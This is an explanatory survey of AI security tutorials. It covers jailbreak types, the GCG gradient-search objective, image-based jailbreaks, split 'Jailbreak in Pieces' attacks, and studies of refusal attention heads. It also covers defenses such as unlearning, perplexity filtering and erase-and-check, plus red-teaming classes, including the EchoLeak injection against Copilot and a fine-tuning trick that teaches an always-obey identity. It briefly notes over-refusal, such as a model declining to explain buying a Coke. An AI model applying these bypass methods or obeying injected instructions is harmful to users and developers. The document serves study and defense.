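The survey describes two more differences between jailbreaks and attacks on image classifiers. An image attack needs a limit on the noise, because otherwise the attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, which the classifier would correctly label "gibbon". A jailbreak needs no such limit, since there is no equally trivial way to get the forbidden answer. The second difference is that an attack on a classifier causes an error, while a jailbreak causes an output that the developer wanted to prevent, which may be dangerous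 because it is entirely accurate.

Many jailbreaks also contain no computed noise. Shayegani and colleagues describe an early study that sorted 78 handwritten jailbreaks for ChatGPT into three types. The most common draws the model into a fictional scenario, another shifts its attention to a different task, and the third claims some special privilege that lifts the rules. All of these are readable English, so the panda example doesn't explain well how they work, and a defense that looks for strange text will miss them.

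Fu and colleagues also respond to an objection often raised by people outside the field, that anyone can find this information with a search engine. They reply that the information matters less than control of the model. An attacker who can steer a model may make it encourage self-harm or spread propaganda. A medical assistant might reveal patients' records, and a programming assistant might write code with a flaw that the attacker can exploit later. This is a good answer for assistants with access to private data or other people's software, but a weaker one for a chatbot that only repeats public facts to the person who asked.

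### What gradient search minimizes

The gibberish on the slide came from an automated method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, an explanation from the AI security company Gray Swan, describes the objective. Someone who has downloaded an open model can compute the exact probability that it will give any particular reply. The attacker can therefore compare the probability of a refusal with that of a reply that begins by agreeing to help, and look for text that favors the second.

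Let x be the harmful request, s the tokens the attacker adds to it, and y the target reply. The attacker wants to

minimize over s: −log p(y | x, s)

Here p(y | x, s) is the probability that the model gives reply y to the request with the added tokens. The negative logarithm turns a high probability into a low loss. A target reply with a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of about 6.9, and one with a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.7. A language model produces its reply one token at a time, so the loss is a sum over the tokens of the reply:

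−log p(y | x, s) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, s, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Each term measures how surprising the next token of the target is, given everything before it. Developers minimize the same quantity when they train a language model, by adjusting its weights. The attacker leaves the weights fixed and changes part of the text instead.

The panda attack accepted any wrong label, whereas a jailbreak of this kind aims at one chosen output.

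The target is usually only the opening of a reply, because a model that starts to agree tends to continue. The objective does not measure whether the rest of the answer is correct or useful. *Jailbreaking Presentation*, a 2025 slide deck from the University of Stirling, describes experiments by Nikolic and colleagues on the "jailbreak tax", the loss in a model's performance after a jailbreak. The tax varied greatly between attack methods, and it also affected more capable models. An attack success rate that counts every reply with a compliant opening will therefore overstate how useful the replies are to an attacker.

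### Pixels and tokens

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. Its vision encoder turns a picture into a list of vectors, and the language model processes these alongside the vectors for the words. In his slides for this part of the tutorial, Erfan Shayegani shows an attack through the image next to one through the text. Both target a specific hateful reply and use gradients to find an input that produces it.

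The image attack comes from Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. They collected 66 derogatory sentences y₁ to y₆₆ and looked for one image x′ that made all of them likely:

minimize over x′ in B: Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | x′)

B is the set of images the attacker may use. In some runs it contained every possible image, and in others only those within a fixed ℓ∞ distance of a starting picture, again a panda. To solve the optimization problem, Qi and colleagues used projected gradient descent, the standard method from earlier research on adversarial images.

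Apart from the request x, this is the same objective as before, but the attacker now changes tokens instead of pixels. Pixels can be changed slightly, and the gradient accurately predicts the effect of small changes. A token can only be replaced with another entry from a fixed vocabulary, and even the nearest entry may be too far away for the gradient's prediction to hold. The attacker therefore needs extra computation to find out which substitutions help.

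Images also give an attacker far more choices than text. In MiniGPT-4, one of the open models that Qi and colleagues attacked, an image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up as much of the model's input as 32 text tokens. There are about 10^362,507 such images, but only 10^128 texts of 32 words drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary. Both sets are too large to search exhaustively, so the continuity of pixel values probably matters more than the number of images.

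Shayegani's slide describes the image attack as 12 times faster per iteration. In the paper, both attacks ran for 5,000 iterations, and the text attack needed roughly 12 times the computation. The text attack also reached a worse value of the objective, even when the image attack could change each pixel value in the original panda image by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Qi and colleagues paired each attack with 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten replies to each instruction and judged the replies by hand. The table gives the share of MiniGPT-4's replies that were harmful.

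| Input added to the instruction | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Altered image, at most 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Altered image, no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Altered text, no limit | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The most surprising result is that the attack made the model more permissive in general. The 66 sentences were only insults and expressions of hatred, yet the image also made the model more willing to give advice on violent crime.

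Other parts of the table call for some caution. When given an ordinary image, MiniGPT-4 answered half of the requests about violence and crime, so it had little safety training to defeat. The text attack cut that figure by more than half, though a jailbreak is meant to raise it. This suggests that text optimized on a narrow set of insults can steer a model away from the subject of the request.

The 12-fold figure is also limited because Qi and colleagues used an older text method, AutoPrompt. GCG appeared only after the first version of their paper. The slide names both methods as textual attackers, so a listener could easily mistake the number for a measurement of GCG. Qi and colleagues warned that better search over text might narrow the gap, and that no theory guarantees images will always be easier.

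They also tested a model with stronger safety training, LLaVA built on Meta's Llama-2-Chat. On a benchmark of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, a white-box attack, which uses the model's weights, raised the share of toxic replies from 9.2 to 52.3 percent. An attacker without the weights can instead compute an image on another model, but this was much less effective. An image computed on MiniGPT-4 and then shown to LLaVA raised the share only to 17.9 percent.

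As a defense, Qi and colleagues tried DiffPure, which adds random noise to an image and then uses an image-generating model to restore a clean version. With the unlimited attack image, the share of toxic replies from MiniGPT-4 fell from 66 percent to between 31 and 34 percent, about the same as with an ordinary picture. The defense worked worst on the faintest attack, which a person would be least likely to notice. There the share fell from 53.6 percent to between 37.5 and 49.8 percent, depending on the amount of noise. None of these attacks was designed to get past DiffPure, and Qi and colleagues expected such an adaptive attack to do better.

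### Abilities that safety training does not reach

The tutorial begins its explanation of why jailbreaks exist with the difference between pretraining and safety training. Pretraining uses an enormous and varied body of text. Safety training comes later and uses much less data, mostly clear requests in ordinary language. According to *Causes of Vulnerabilities in LLM*, the slides for this part, this difference leads to two problems.

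One reason jailbreaks work is that the model's objectives can conflict. Developers train the model to be both helpful and harmless, and an attacker can write a request that leads it to put helpfulness first. Shayegani and colleagues add a third objective, continuing text plausibly. If the model already seems to have agreed earlier in the conversation, a refusal becomes an unlikely continuation.

The other is mismatched generalization, in which the model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover. A large model can read Morse code, common text encodings, and languages with little training data, although its safety training may have included almost none of these. The slides also give the example of irrelevant material. Web pages are full of clutter, so a model learns in pretraining to find the point of a messy document. The examples in safety training are clean, so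 a harmful request surrounded by clutter may not resemble any of them.

On this account, making a model larger can make it less safe, because the larger model can interpret more kinds of input and the safety data has not expanded to cover them. The slides recommend "safety-capability parity", meaning that the safety mechanism should be as capable as the model it protects. This is a reasonable goal, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a developer has reached it.

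Shayegani illustrates the idea with a diagram. A large region represents all the inputs that could lead to harmful output, and a smaller region inside it represents those that safety training covers. Attackers use inputs in the large region that fall outside the smaller one. Adding images enlarges the outer region enormously, while the inner one stays the same if developers do safety training only on text.

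The tutorial's main evidence is *Jailbreak in Pieces*, a paper by Shayegani, Yue Dong and Nael Abu-Ghazaleh. They split a harmful request into an image of, for instance, a weapon and a harmless sentence that refers to the weapon only as the object in the image. The model refused the request when it was written out in full but answered the split version. This is close to a controlled comparison, because the language model and the request stayed the same and only the format changed. It is good evidence that refusals learned from text don't automatically carry over to images.

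A filter would easily catch a plain picture of a weapon, so Shayegani and colleagues also built a disguised version. The language model receives only the vectors that the vision encoder produces from an image. If two images produce nearly the same vectors, the language model treats them alike, even if a person sees a weapon in one and nothing alarming in the other. The attacker needs white-box access only to the encoder, which is realistic because many developers build their systems around an unmodified public encoder, such as OpenAI's CLIP. The survey reports that the attacks kept working after LLaVA's developers replaced its language model, Vicuna, with Llama 2, which had better safety training.

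The same slides show that an attacker could also use such an image to carry a prompt injection or make an assistant call the wrong tool. In one experiment with several cooperating models, an image compromised one model, which then passed the image on to the others.

Two years later, some commercial products still had this gap. At ICML's *Oral 3F AI Safety & Jailbreaks* session in July 2026, Jiacheng Hou and colleagues reported attacks on image editing models that take instructions from marks and writing inside the picture. The attacks used no harmful text outside the image and succeeded up to 80.9 percent of the time on Nano Banana Pro and 70.1 percent on GPT-Image-1.5. These figures aren't comparable with those for MiniGPT-4, because the products edit pictures rather than hold conversations, but the weakness is the one Shayegani's diagram predicts.

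The diagram is limited as an explanation because nobody has measured the two regions, and because any successful jailbreak can be described afterwards as a point that safety training missed. It is most useful when it predicts where attacks will work, as it did for images.

### Can any filter be complete?

The slides on causes then present a more pessimistic argument about filters. Suppose someone claims to have a perfect malware detector. An attacker could write a program that contains a copy of the detector, runs it on the program itself, and does damage only if the detector labels the program safe. The program is therefore harmful if labeled safe and harmless if labeled harmful, so no perfect detector exists. According to the slides, filtering a language model's output is undecidable in the same way.

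The argument is valid for programs, but it proves less than the slides suggest. It rules out only a detector that is right about every possible program, and antivirus software is useful without meeting that standard. The survey includes a more practical version by David Glukhov and colleagues. A capable model can write its answer in a code that the user knows how to reverse, and a filter that can't read the code can't judge the answer. An attacker can also split a forbidden task into parts that are each harmless, so even a filter that judged every message correctly would let the whole task through.

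Shayegani and colleagues also cite a theorem by Yotam Wolf and colleagues about safety training. Within a simplified mathematical model, if training makes a bad behavior less likely but not impossible, there is always a prompt that brings it out. This fits the experience of the past few years. Defenders can still hope to make such prompts harder to find, since the theorem doesn't establish how hard that is.

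The last cause the tutorial covers is fine-tuning. Much of this material overlaps with what Xiao had taught in June, but the slides add a case that gets around the checks a company might run for harmful material in its customers' training data. The data contained no such material and only taught the model a new identity that always obeys, along with innocuous examples.

### What happens inside the model

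The tutorial explained jailbreaks by the kinds of input that work. Researchers have since studied what changes inside a model when a jailbreak succeeds. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) examined two open models from Meta, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They focused on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each model has 1,024 attention heads.

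Their starting point was an earlier finding that a single direction in a model's internal activations largely governs whether it refuses. To find this direction, researchers average the activations at a middle layer over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

If h is the model's activation on a new request, the dot product of h and r measures how strongly the model tends toward refusal. Yin and colleagues traced this signal back through the network to estimate each attention head's contribution. They then compared harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and jailbroken versions of the same harmful requests, which it answered.

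Some heads in the early layers responded to a plainly harmful request, but the jailbreak suppressed them. Some heads in the middle layers also responded to the harmful request, and responded even more strongly to the jailbroken version. The model still represented the request as harmful while answering it. Yin and colleagues conclude that attacks may bypass safety training without breaking it.

To test whether the first group matters, they suppressed some of its heads directly and sent harmful requests with no jailbreak. Suppressing eight heads raised the share of requests that the model answered from zero to more than 95 percent. This shows that suppressing the heads is enough to cause the failure, though Yin and colleagues acknowledge that not every jailbreak necessarily works this way.

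An earlier paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025), is consistent with these findings. For each prompt, it measured the combined influence of the eight most safety-relevant heads in Llama 2, and found it consistently lower under several kinds of jailbreak. It proposes spreading safety over more of the network.

These results complicate the tutorial's diagram. If a jailbreak worked by moving a request outside the region that safety training covers, the model would probably stop recognizing the request as harmful. In these experiments the model still recognized harmful requests but did not refuse them, which looks more like the conflict of objectives. Each explanation could be right for different attacks. Yin and colleagues tested gradient-based and other automated attacks, along with prompts that contain many worked examples. They did not test images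 or rare languages, where missing coverage is the more natural explanation.

The evidence also comes from a small subset of about 10,000 attack attempts: the 378 on Llama 2 and 176 on Llama 3 in which the model refused the original prompt but answered the attacked version. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards, and a preliminary analysis of a 70-billion-parameter model had too few successful attacks to support strong conclusions.

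Because the signal of harm persists, a defender with access to the activations can still detect it and block the request. Yin and colleagues built a detector that works this way without any training, and it performed competitively on standard safety benchmarks.

### The defense tree

Md Abdullah Al Mamun's slides arrange defenses in a tree, divided first by when they act. During training, developers can use adversarial training or alignment methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback or unlearning. When the model is in use, they can filter its inputs or process its responses. The slides' example of processing responses is SmoothLLM, which runs the model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote on the results. Al Mamun spends the most time on SmoothLLM, unlearning, perplexity filtering and erase-and-check, all from 2023 papers.

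#### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove a behavior that a model has already learned. The version in the tutorial comes from Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*. It takes a collection of harmful prompts and replies and reverses the usual direction of training:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + λ ∇ℓ(θₜ)

Here θₜ is the model's weights at step t, ℓ is the loss on a harmful reply, and λ is the step size. Ordinary training has a minus sign and makes the text in the data more likely. Using a plus sign instead, which is called gradient ascent, makes the harmful replies less likely.

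The method needs only examples of what the model should not say, which are easy to collect from user reports or red-teaming. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also needs examples of good answers, which people often have to write. Yao and colleagues report better alignment than RLHF with 2 percent of its computing time. Al Mamun's table gives their results for Llama-2 7B.

| Method | Harmful replies | Leaks of protected text | Hallucinations |
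|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.5% | 81% | 45.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 52.5% | 81% | 43.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 0% | 8.5% |
| Gradient ascent with mismatch | 3% | 1% | 8.5% |

The mismatch variant also trains the model to give unrelated replies to the harmful prompts. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) explains that the variant has another term that keeps the model's behavior close to the original to protect its usefulness.

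The share of harmful replies fell from 51.5 to 1 percent, but a reply counts as harmless even if it is nonsense. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that, without examples of good answers, the best one can hope for is that the model stops giving bad ones. In one experiment, a smaller model still gave harmful replies after 200 batches of training, although its loss on such replies had already risen above 60. After 1,000 batches, it replied to harmful prompts with blank space. Pure gradient ascent also damaged its answers to ordinary questions, turning some into gibberish.

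The table's 1 percent figure also comes from new harmful questions asked plainly, not from jailbreaks, and this limitation matters more in a tutorial about attacks. The result shows that unlearning can partly substitute for safety training on a model that has had none. It gives no reason to think that the new behavior would resist an attacker any better than other safety training does.

Researchers now mostly treat gradient ascent as a baseline to improve on, as *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* did in 2024. The side effects have been hard to remove. For example, *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025) prints a reply from a model treated with a newer method, WAGLE, that repeats a polite refusal until the words get out of order.

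#### Perplexity filtering

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a piece of text. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

If the model gives the tokens a geometric average probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. Fluent English scores low and a random string of tokens scores very high. Neel Jain and colleagues proposed blocking any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. A second version scores the prompt in short windows, so that a long fluent passage can't hide a short garbled one.

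Without the filter, the gradient-search attacks in Al Mamun's table succeeded 79 percent of the time on Vicuna-7B and 96 percent on Guanaco-7B, two open chatbots. Across five models, the basic filter let through at most 1 percent of the attack prompts, and the windowed version let through none.

The filter let through all the plainly worded harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. This is correct behavior for a filter of this kind, which detects odd text and leaves harmful intent to the model's safety training. For the same reason, it doesn't stop the 78 handwritten jailbreaks or an image paired with a harmless sentence.

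Al Mamun notes that the filter also dropped many normal instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests. People paste in error messages and product codes, misspell words and switch between languages. Language models predict such text poorly, so a strict threshold causes over-refusal. Loosening it makes the filter easier for attackers to evade.

Perplexity filtering is still considered effective against GCG, its original target. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) write in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* that existing defenses easily detect the incoherent strings GCG produces, so such attacks have little practical impact. Attackers can respond by searching for fluent text, as Turbal and colleagues set out to do. Perplexity filtering is now best seen as a first check that takes little compute and removes one family of attacks.

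#### Erase-and-check

Aounon Kumar and colleagues wanted a defense that no added text could defeat. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter to label the original prompt, and versions of it with some tokens removed, as harmful or safe. If the filter labels any version as harmful, the system rejects the prompt.

The guarantee follows from how erase-and-check tests prompts. Suppose an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful prompt P that the filter recognizes. The defender checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d. One of these versions is P itself, which the filter labels as harmful, so the system rejects the prompt whatever the suffix was. If the filter recognizes 95 percent of harmful prompts in their original form, erase-and-check catches at least 95 percent of them with any suffix of up to d tokens,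 even if the attacker knows everything about the defense.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker can put the extra tokens. For a suffix of up to 20 tokens, the defender needs 21 checks. If the attacker can scatter tokens anywhere in the prompt, the defender has to try every combination of positions. A prompt of 30 tokens with up to three additions requires 4,526 checks, and the number grows quickly with longer prompts or more additions.

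More checks also mean more false alarms. If a filter wrongly flagged 1 percent of safe texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would reject about 19 percent of safe prompts. The real figure should be lower, because errors on such similar texts are far from independent. But the survey confirms that accuracy tends to fall as the defense has to allow for longer attacks.

The method also assumes that removing tokens from a safe prompt leaves it safe. This is usually true, but removing the last word of "How do I build a bomb shelter?" turns a harmless question into a harmful one.

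The 2023 proof for erase-and-check is still sound, but it covers little of what attackers do. It applies only when the original request is still present, word for word, among a limited number of added tokens, so it doesn't cover requests that are translated, encoded, rewritten as fiction or half moved into an image. It does cover garbled suffixes, but a perplexity filter catches those with a single check. Erase-and-check is therefore more valuable as a demonstration that something about a language model's safety can be proved than as a component to put in front of a model.

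## Red-teaming taught as an exercise: NAACL 2025 and FLAIRS 2026

The 2024 tutorials taught attacks and defenses through slides. In two later tutorials, participants test systems themselves. At NAACL 2025, they tried to make chatbots misbehave in any way they could. At FLAIRS 2026, the conference of the Florida Artificial Intelligence Research Society, they work through prepared attacks and a defense for each.

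### An hour of testing by hand

Nagireddy, Feffer and Baldini (2025) named their NAACL tutorial *DAMAGeR*, for "Deploying Automatic and Manual Approaches to GenAI Red-teaming". Manish Nagireddy works at IBM Research, Michael Feffer at Carnegie Mellon University and Ioana Baldini at Bloomberg. The half-day tutorial requires no background and starts with 90 minutes of lectures on the risks of generative AI, past public red-teaming events, ways of attacking models by hand or with other models, and testing tools such as garak and PyRIT. An hour of practice follows, and the last half hour covers what red-teaming cannot address.

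Participants need only a laptop with an internet connection. They practice on Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone can chat with models from many companies and compare the replies. In the first round, pairs look for failures of their choice. In the second, each pair focuses on one risk, and in the third, larger groups again choose their own targets. After each round, everyone discusses which techniques worked and which topics drew bad replies.

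In earlier exercises, some testers with little time kept returning to whichever kind of harmful output was easiest to produce and left harder risks untested. The second round prevents this by assigning a risk to test.

Nagireddy and colleagues plan to alternate about 15 minutes of testing with 15 minutes of rest and discussion, partly because reading harmful text is tiring and can be upsetting. The schedule looks too tight, since three such rounds take 90 minutes and the outline allots 60. Even 15 minutes of testing is short for a hard target. On Crucible, a website where people practice attacking guarded language models, those who solved a challenge took a median of 22 minutes, and 41 percent of users never solved one. Participants at NAACL had an easier task, since any bad reply from any model would count.

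The half hour on limits covers the point that red-teaming is no substitute for other ways of holding developers to account. It also covers algorithmic monoculture, in which many organizations rely on the same model. If every employer in a city screened applicants with one model, a person it undervalued would get no interviews. Testing the model's replies one by one would not reveal this harm, because it depends on how many employers use the model.

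Nagireddy and Baldini had taught an earlier version with Bernat Guillén Pegueroles at KDD, a data mining conference, in 2024. About 30 to 40 people took part. The presenters estimated 30 to 50 participants for NAACL but have not published a count. They describe audience engagement as the highlight of the KDD session and of another session at the AAAI conference in 2025. They published no results on what participants learned.

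### People or programs

Nagireddy and colleagues want to balance manual and automatic testing, but their outline covers automatic methods only in the lectures. Participants spend the practice hour typing prompts by hand. The value of this exercise depends on what people can do that programs can't.

The largest comparison, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 Crucible challenges. Users who automated at least part of their work solved 69.5 percent of the challenges they tried, while those who worked only by hand solved 47.6 percent. On some challenges that required creative reasoning, successful manual users were about five times faster.

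This gap probably exaggerates the benefit of automation, because users chose their own method, and those who write scripts are likely to be more skilled and persistent than those who type a few prompts. Mulla and colleagues also initially labelled sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated, which adds to the exaggeration because people who tried briefly and gave up mostly counted as failed manual attempts.

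They recommend that people devise the strategy and programs carry it out. Their figures don't obviously support this, since users who mixed the two methods solved 63.1 percent of challenges and those who relied entirely on automation solved 76.9 percent. But people may well turn to a mixture when their first approach fails, which would lower the success rate for mixing even if it is a good idea. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives two more reasons to be cautious about such comparisons. Human entrants range from experts to novices, and a program may make orders of magnitude more attempts.

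Automated attackers have improved much since then. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. The attacking model earns a reward when it causes a valid failure, and the defending models earn one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. Because they all train together, each side keeps facing stronger opponents. On scenarios from a 2025 competition, GPT-Red found more working attacks than the human competitors. Even GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, roughly matched the humans when it had only one try. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 to resist prompt injections.

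The better justification for teaching manual practice in a tutorial is therefore that people decide what to look for, since it can no longer be that they are best at finding the prompt that works. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that automated methods outperform people within a fixed list of harms but can't detect that the list is incomplete. Gaikwad compares this with cryptography. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and found that thieves exploited faulty installations and careless procedures. Almost none of the fraud came from breaking the mathematics, the part that cryptographers studied.

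Gaikwad also ran a small test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The model gave no unsafe replies to 75 harmful requests in English. When a program translated the same requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, 35 of the 375 replies were unsafe. Another model judged the replies, and no native speaker checked its verdicts.

The test supports a narrower claim than Gaikwad's. Its requests came from an existing English list, so it found a gap in the languages covered but provides little evidence about kinds of harm that nobody had listed. It used automatic translation and judging and took about two hours on one laptop, and the essential human contribution was deciding to test other languages.

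A class can teach people how to make that decision, and teaching it fits the presenters' view that red-teaming needs people with varied backgrounds. The stated aim of the KDD version, *Dare to Diversify*, was to extend testing to people these systems directly affect. For NAACL, the presenters planned to invite groups such as Black in AI and Queer in AI. This is sensible, although language researchers are still a narrow sample of chatbot users.

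### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer had already criticized the practice that the tutorial teaches. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six red-teaming exercises, most of them by AI companies, and 104 research papers to find out whether red-teaming was defined clearly enough for governments to require it. In October 2023, President Biden had issued an executive order that mentioned red-teaming eight times and described it as a structured effort to find flaws, often in cooperation with the developer. The order did not specify which flaws to look for, who should look for them or what should happen to the results. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

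Feffer and colleagues found no consistent practice behind the term "red-teaming". Two of the exercises lasted six or seven months before release, whereas crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some teams looked for risks to national security and others for "harmful" behavior in general. The organizers published examples of failures in only half the cases, and none gave the full cost. The public therefore learns very little from a company's statement that it has red-teamed a model. Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting the practice as an answer to every safety concern verges on "security theater", meaning visible precautions that reassure people without protecting them much.

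Feffer and colleagues also report that none of the six exercises led a developer to withhold a model. This is weak evidence that the tests had no influence, because companies rarely publish reports about models they decide not to release. They acknowledge that their cases don't represent the whole field. In every case, red-teaming uncovered harmful behavior that more systematic tests had apparently missed.

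Feffer and colleagues also criticize what researchers test. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with outputs whose harmfulness people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with outputs that Feffer and colleagues consider unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private data. They argue that the first group gets too much attention and that trying to suppress such outputs leads to over-refusal. For example, one model would not explain how to buy a can of Coke. The imbalance is real, but the distinction between the two groups is hard to defend. They put phishing messages in the second group, although companies need examples to train staff to recognize phishing.

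As a remedy, they propose a list of questions for testers. Before the exercise, testers should state which version of the model they are testing, what the threat model is and what counts as success. Afterwards, they should say who will fix the problems and how anyone will check the fix.

GPT-Red is one answer to the criticism, though Wallace and colleagues didn't present it as one. They specify what the attacker can see and change, reject attacks that break those rules, and use the successful attacks directly to train the next model. So red-teaming can be a precise procedure with a definite follow-up. But OpenAI still chooses the goals and tests its own product. Feffer and colleagues warn that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because of a conflict of interest, and a better procedure doesn't remove that conflict.

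Another reply is that some vagueness is useful. If every exercise had to declare its targets in advance, testers would have less reason to look for problems nobody had thought of. Gaikwad has this worry about fixed lists. Feffer and colleagues themselves note that vague instructions can avoid steering testers toward particular problems.

Both sides are partly right, because red-teaming serves two purposes. Open-ended exploration is a good way to discover new failures but a poor basis for telling the public that a model is safe. For public safety claims, the demand for a defined threat model and published results seems right. The open rounds at NAACL teach exploration, while the middle round is closer to a defined test, although the outline sets no criterion for success.

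### Three attacks and their repairs

*Words As Weapons* (Reddy, 2026) is more structured. Pavan Reddy, of George Washington University, guides participants through three attacks on simulated applications and has them add a defense to each. They run prepared code in Google Colab, an online programming service, and keep it afterwards. Reddy presents the tutorial as a course on prompt injection, but only two of the three scenarios involve it.

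In the first, a language model can change a database. An injected instruction, either from the user or from material the model reads, could make the records inaccurate by causing the model to alter or delete them. Defenses for such systems usually restrict what the model may do, like the fixed security rules taught at NAACL 2024. For example, the model might be allowed to look up an order but not cancel one.

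The second scenario imitates EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's emails and documents. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outsider could use a single email to extract confidential data without the recipient clicking on anything. The attack got past both Microsoft's classifier for detecting injections and its link filter. The case is useful in a class because it shows why checking incoming text isn't enough. A stronger defense also restricts which private documents the assistant may consult while it handles a stranger's message, and where its output can send data.

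In the third scenario, a thief steals an image-generating model, which threatens the owner's investment in it. The defense is a watermark. Like the text watermarks taught at NAACL 2024, it helps an owner recognize a copy but doesn't prevent copying, so it restricts the thief much less than the other defenses restrict an attacker.

In the abstract, Reddy names watermarking but describes the defenses overall only as "lightweight" and suitable for research and teaching. Simple defenses suit a class because participants can read the code and see why it works. However, participants who block the attack from the exercise may think they have solved the problem, and stopping one known attack is little evidence that a defense will stop adaptive ones. Reddy also gives participants a repeatable way to evaluate their systems, which they could use to try further attacks at home. No attendance figures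 or learning results have appeared for this tutorial.

### What practice adds to a survey

Practice shows participants how many failed attempts lie behind the success rates reported in a literature survey. On Crucible, fewer than 2 percent of individual attempts worked, yet users eventually solved almost half of the challenges they took on. Someone who has failed 20 times and then succeeded will understand why the number of permitted attempts matters. People working in pairs also have to decide together whether a reply is harmful, and disagreeing shows them the main difficulty in measuring an attack success rate. Reddy's exercises and the coding part of the ICML 2025 tutorial also let participants practice changing a system to protect it.

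Teaching red-teaming as an exercise means covering fewer topics. Chatbot Arena gives only black-box access, so participants at NAACL could not try gradient search, plant a backdoor or look at a model's activations. The NAACL outline also has no unit on defenses, so someone could complete the class without learning how a perplexity filter works. Reddy teaches defenses, but participants in a fully guided class get less practice at finding weaknesses that nobody has pointed out to them.

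Both classes also start from systems that already exist. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces red-teaming to a broader exercise in which a team challenged the assumptions behind a project before it went ahead, and criticizes current practice for focusing on technical flaws in models. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) asks who gets to define problematic behavior. Participants could raise that question in the discussions at NAACL, but pairs who have 15 minutes to test a model in a chat window will mostly look for bad replies.

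## ICML 2025: jailbreaks, robots and agents

*Jailbreaking LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Hassani, Karbasi and Robey, 2025), a tutorial at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025, put particular emphasis on language models that control robots or operate other software. Jailbreaking these models can lead to harmful actions, as well as the kind of bad replies that participants at NAACL 2025 looked for in a chat window. Hamed Hassani works at the University of Pennsylvania and Google, Amin Karbasi at Yale and the security company Robust Intelligence, and Alex Robey at Carnegie Mellon and Gray Swan.

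According to the abstract on ICML's page for *Jailbreaking LLMs and Agentic Systems*, the presenters planned to review recent work on attacks, defenses, evaluation, robots and agents, including its mathematics. They also planned to discuss open problems, because they considered the subject's foundations to be in their infancy, and to go through open-source Python code for leading algorithms. The abstract doesn't name the programs, but the obvious candidates are the code Robey and Hassani have published for an attack, a defense, a benchmark and a method of jailbreaking robots.

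ICML scheduled the tutorial for two and a half hours on the afternoon of July 14. According to Conference Intel's AI-written summary, *Jailbreaking LLMs and Agentic Systems*, the speakers traced jailbreaking from consumer electronics to AI models and then to agents. The summary also criticizes the tutorial for teaching specialists nothing new, though tutorials are usually introductory. Robey's personal website links to slides from 14 talks, but not from this one. ICML (2025) has made its online conference content free to anyone with an account, so its website is the best place to look for a recording.

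Robey, one of the tutorial's presenters, covers much of the same material in two other talks: a February 2024 lecture for a University of Pennsylvania course and a January 2025 talk on robots.

### One definition for several attacks

In his Pennsylvania lecture, *Robustness in the age of LLMs*, Robey presents jailbreaking as the third stage of a longer history. The first stage was work on adversarial examples, which began around 2012. The second, from about 2019, dealt with models given data unlike their training data. He describes each stage as more realistic than the one before, and organizes all three around attacks, defenses and leaderboards. The ICML tutorial's subtitle, "Attacks, Defenses, and Evaluations", follows nearly the same order.

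The lecture then defines a jailbreaking attack as a search. The attacker has a goal G, such as a harmful request, and looks for a prompt P that solves

max over P: Pr[ JB(LLM(P), G) = 1 ]

LLM(P) is the model's reply to the prompt. JB is a judge that returns 1 if the reply is objectionable and 0 otherwise.

Known attacks are special cases of this problem. A handwritten jailbreak inserts the goal into a fixed template, so it involves no search. The gradient search taught at ACL 2024 restricts P to the request followed by a suffix, and uses a judge that only checks whether the reply begins with a chosen phrase. Taking logarithms then gives the loss that GCG minimizes.

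Most of the difficulty in this definition lies in JB. Robey lists three ways to build a judge: search the reply for a particular string, ask a general-purpose language model, or use a classifier trained to recognize unsafe text.

### A second language model as the attacker

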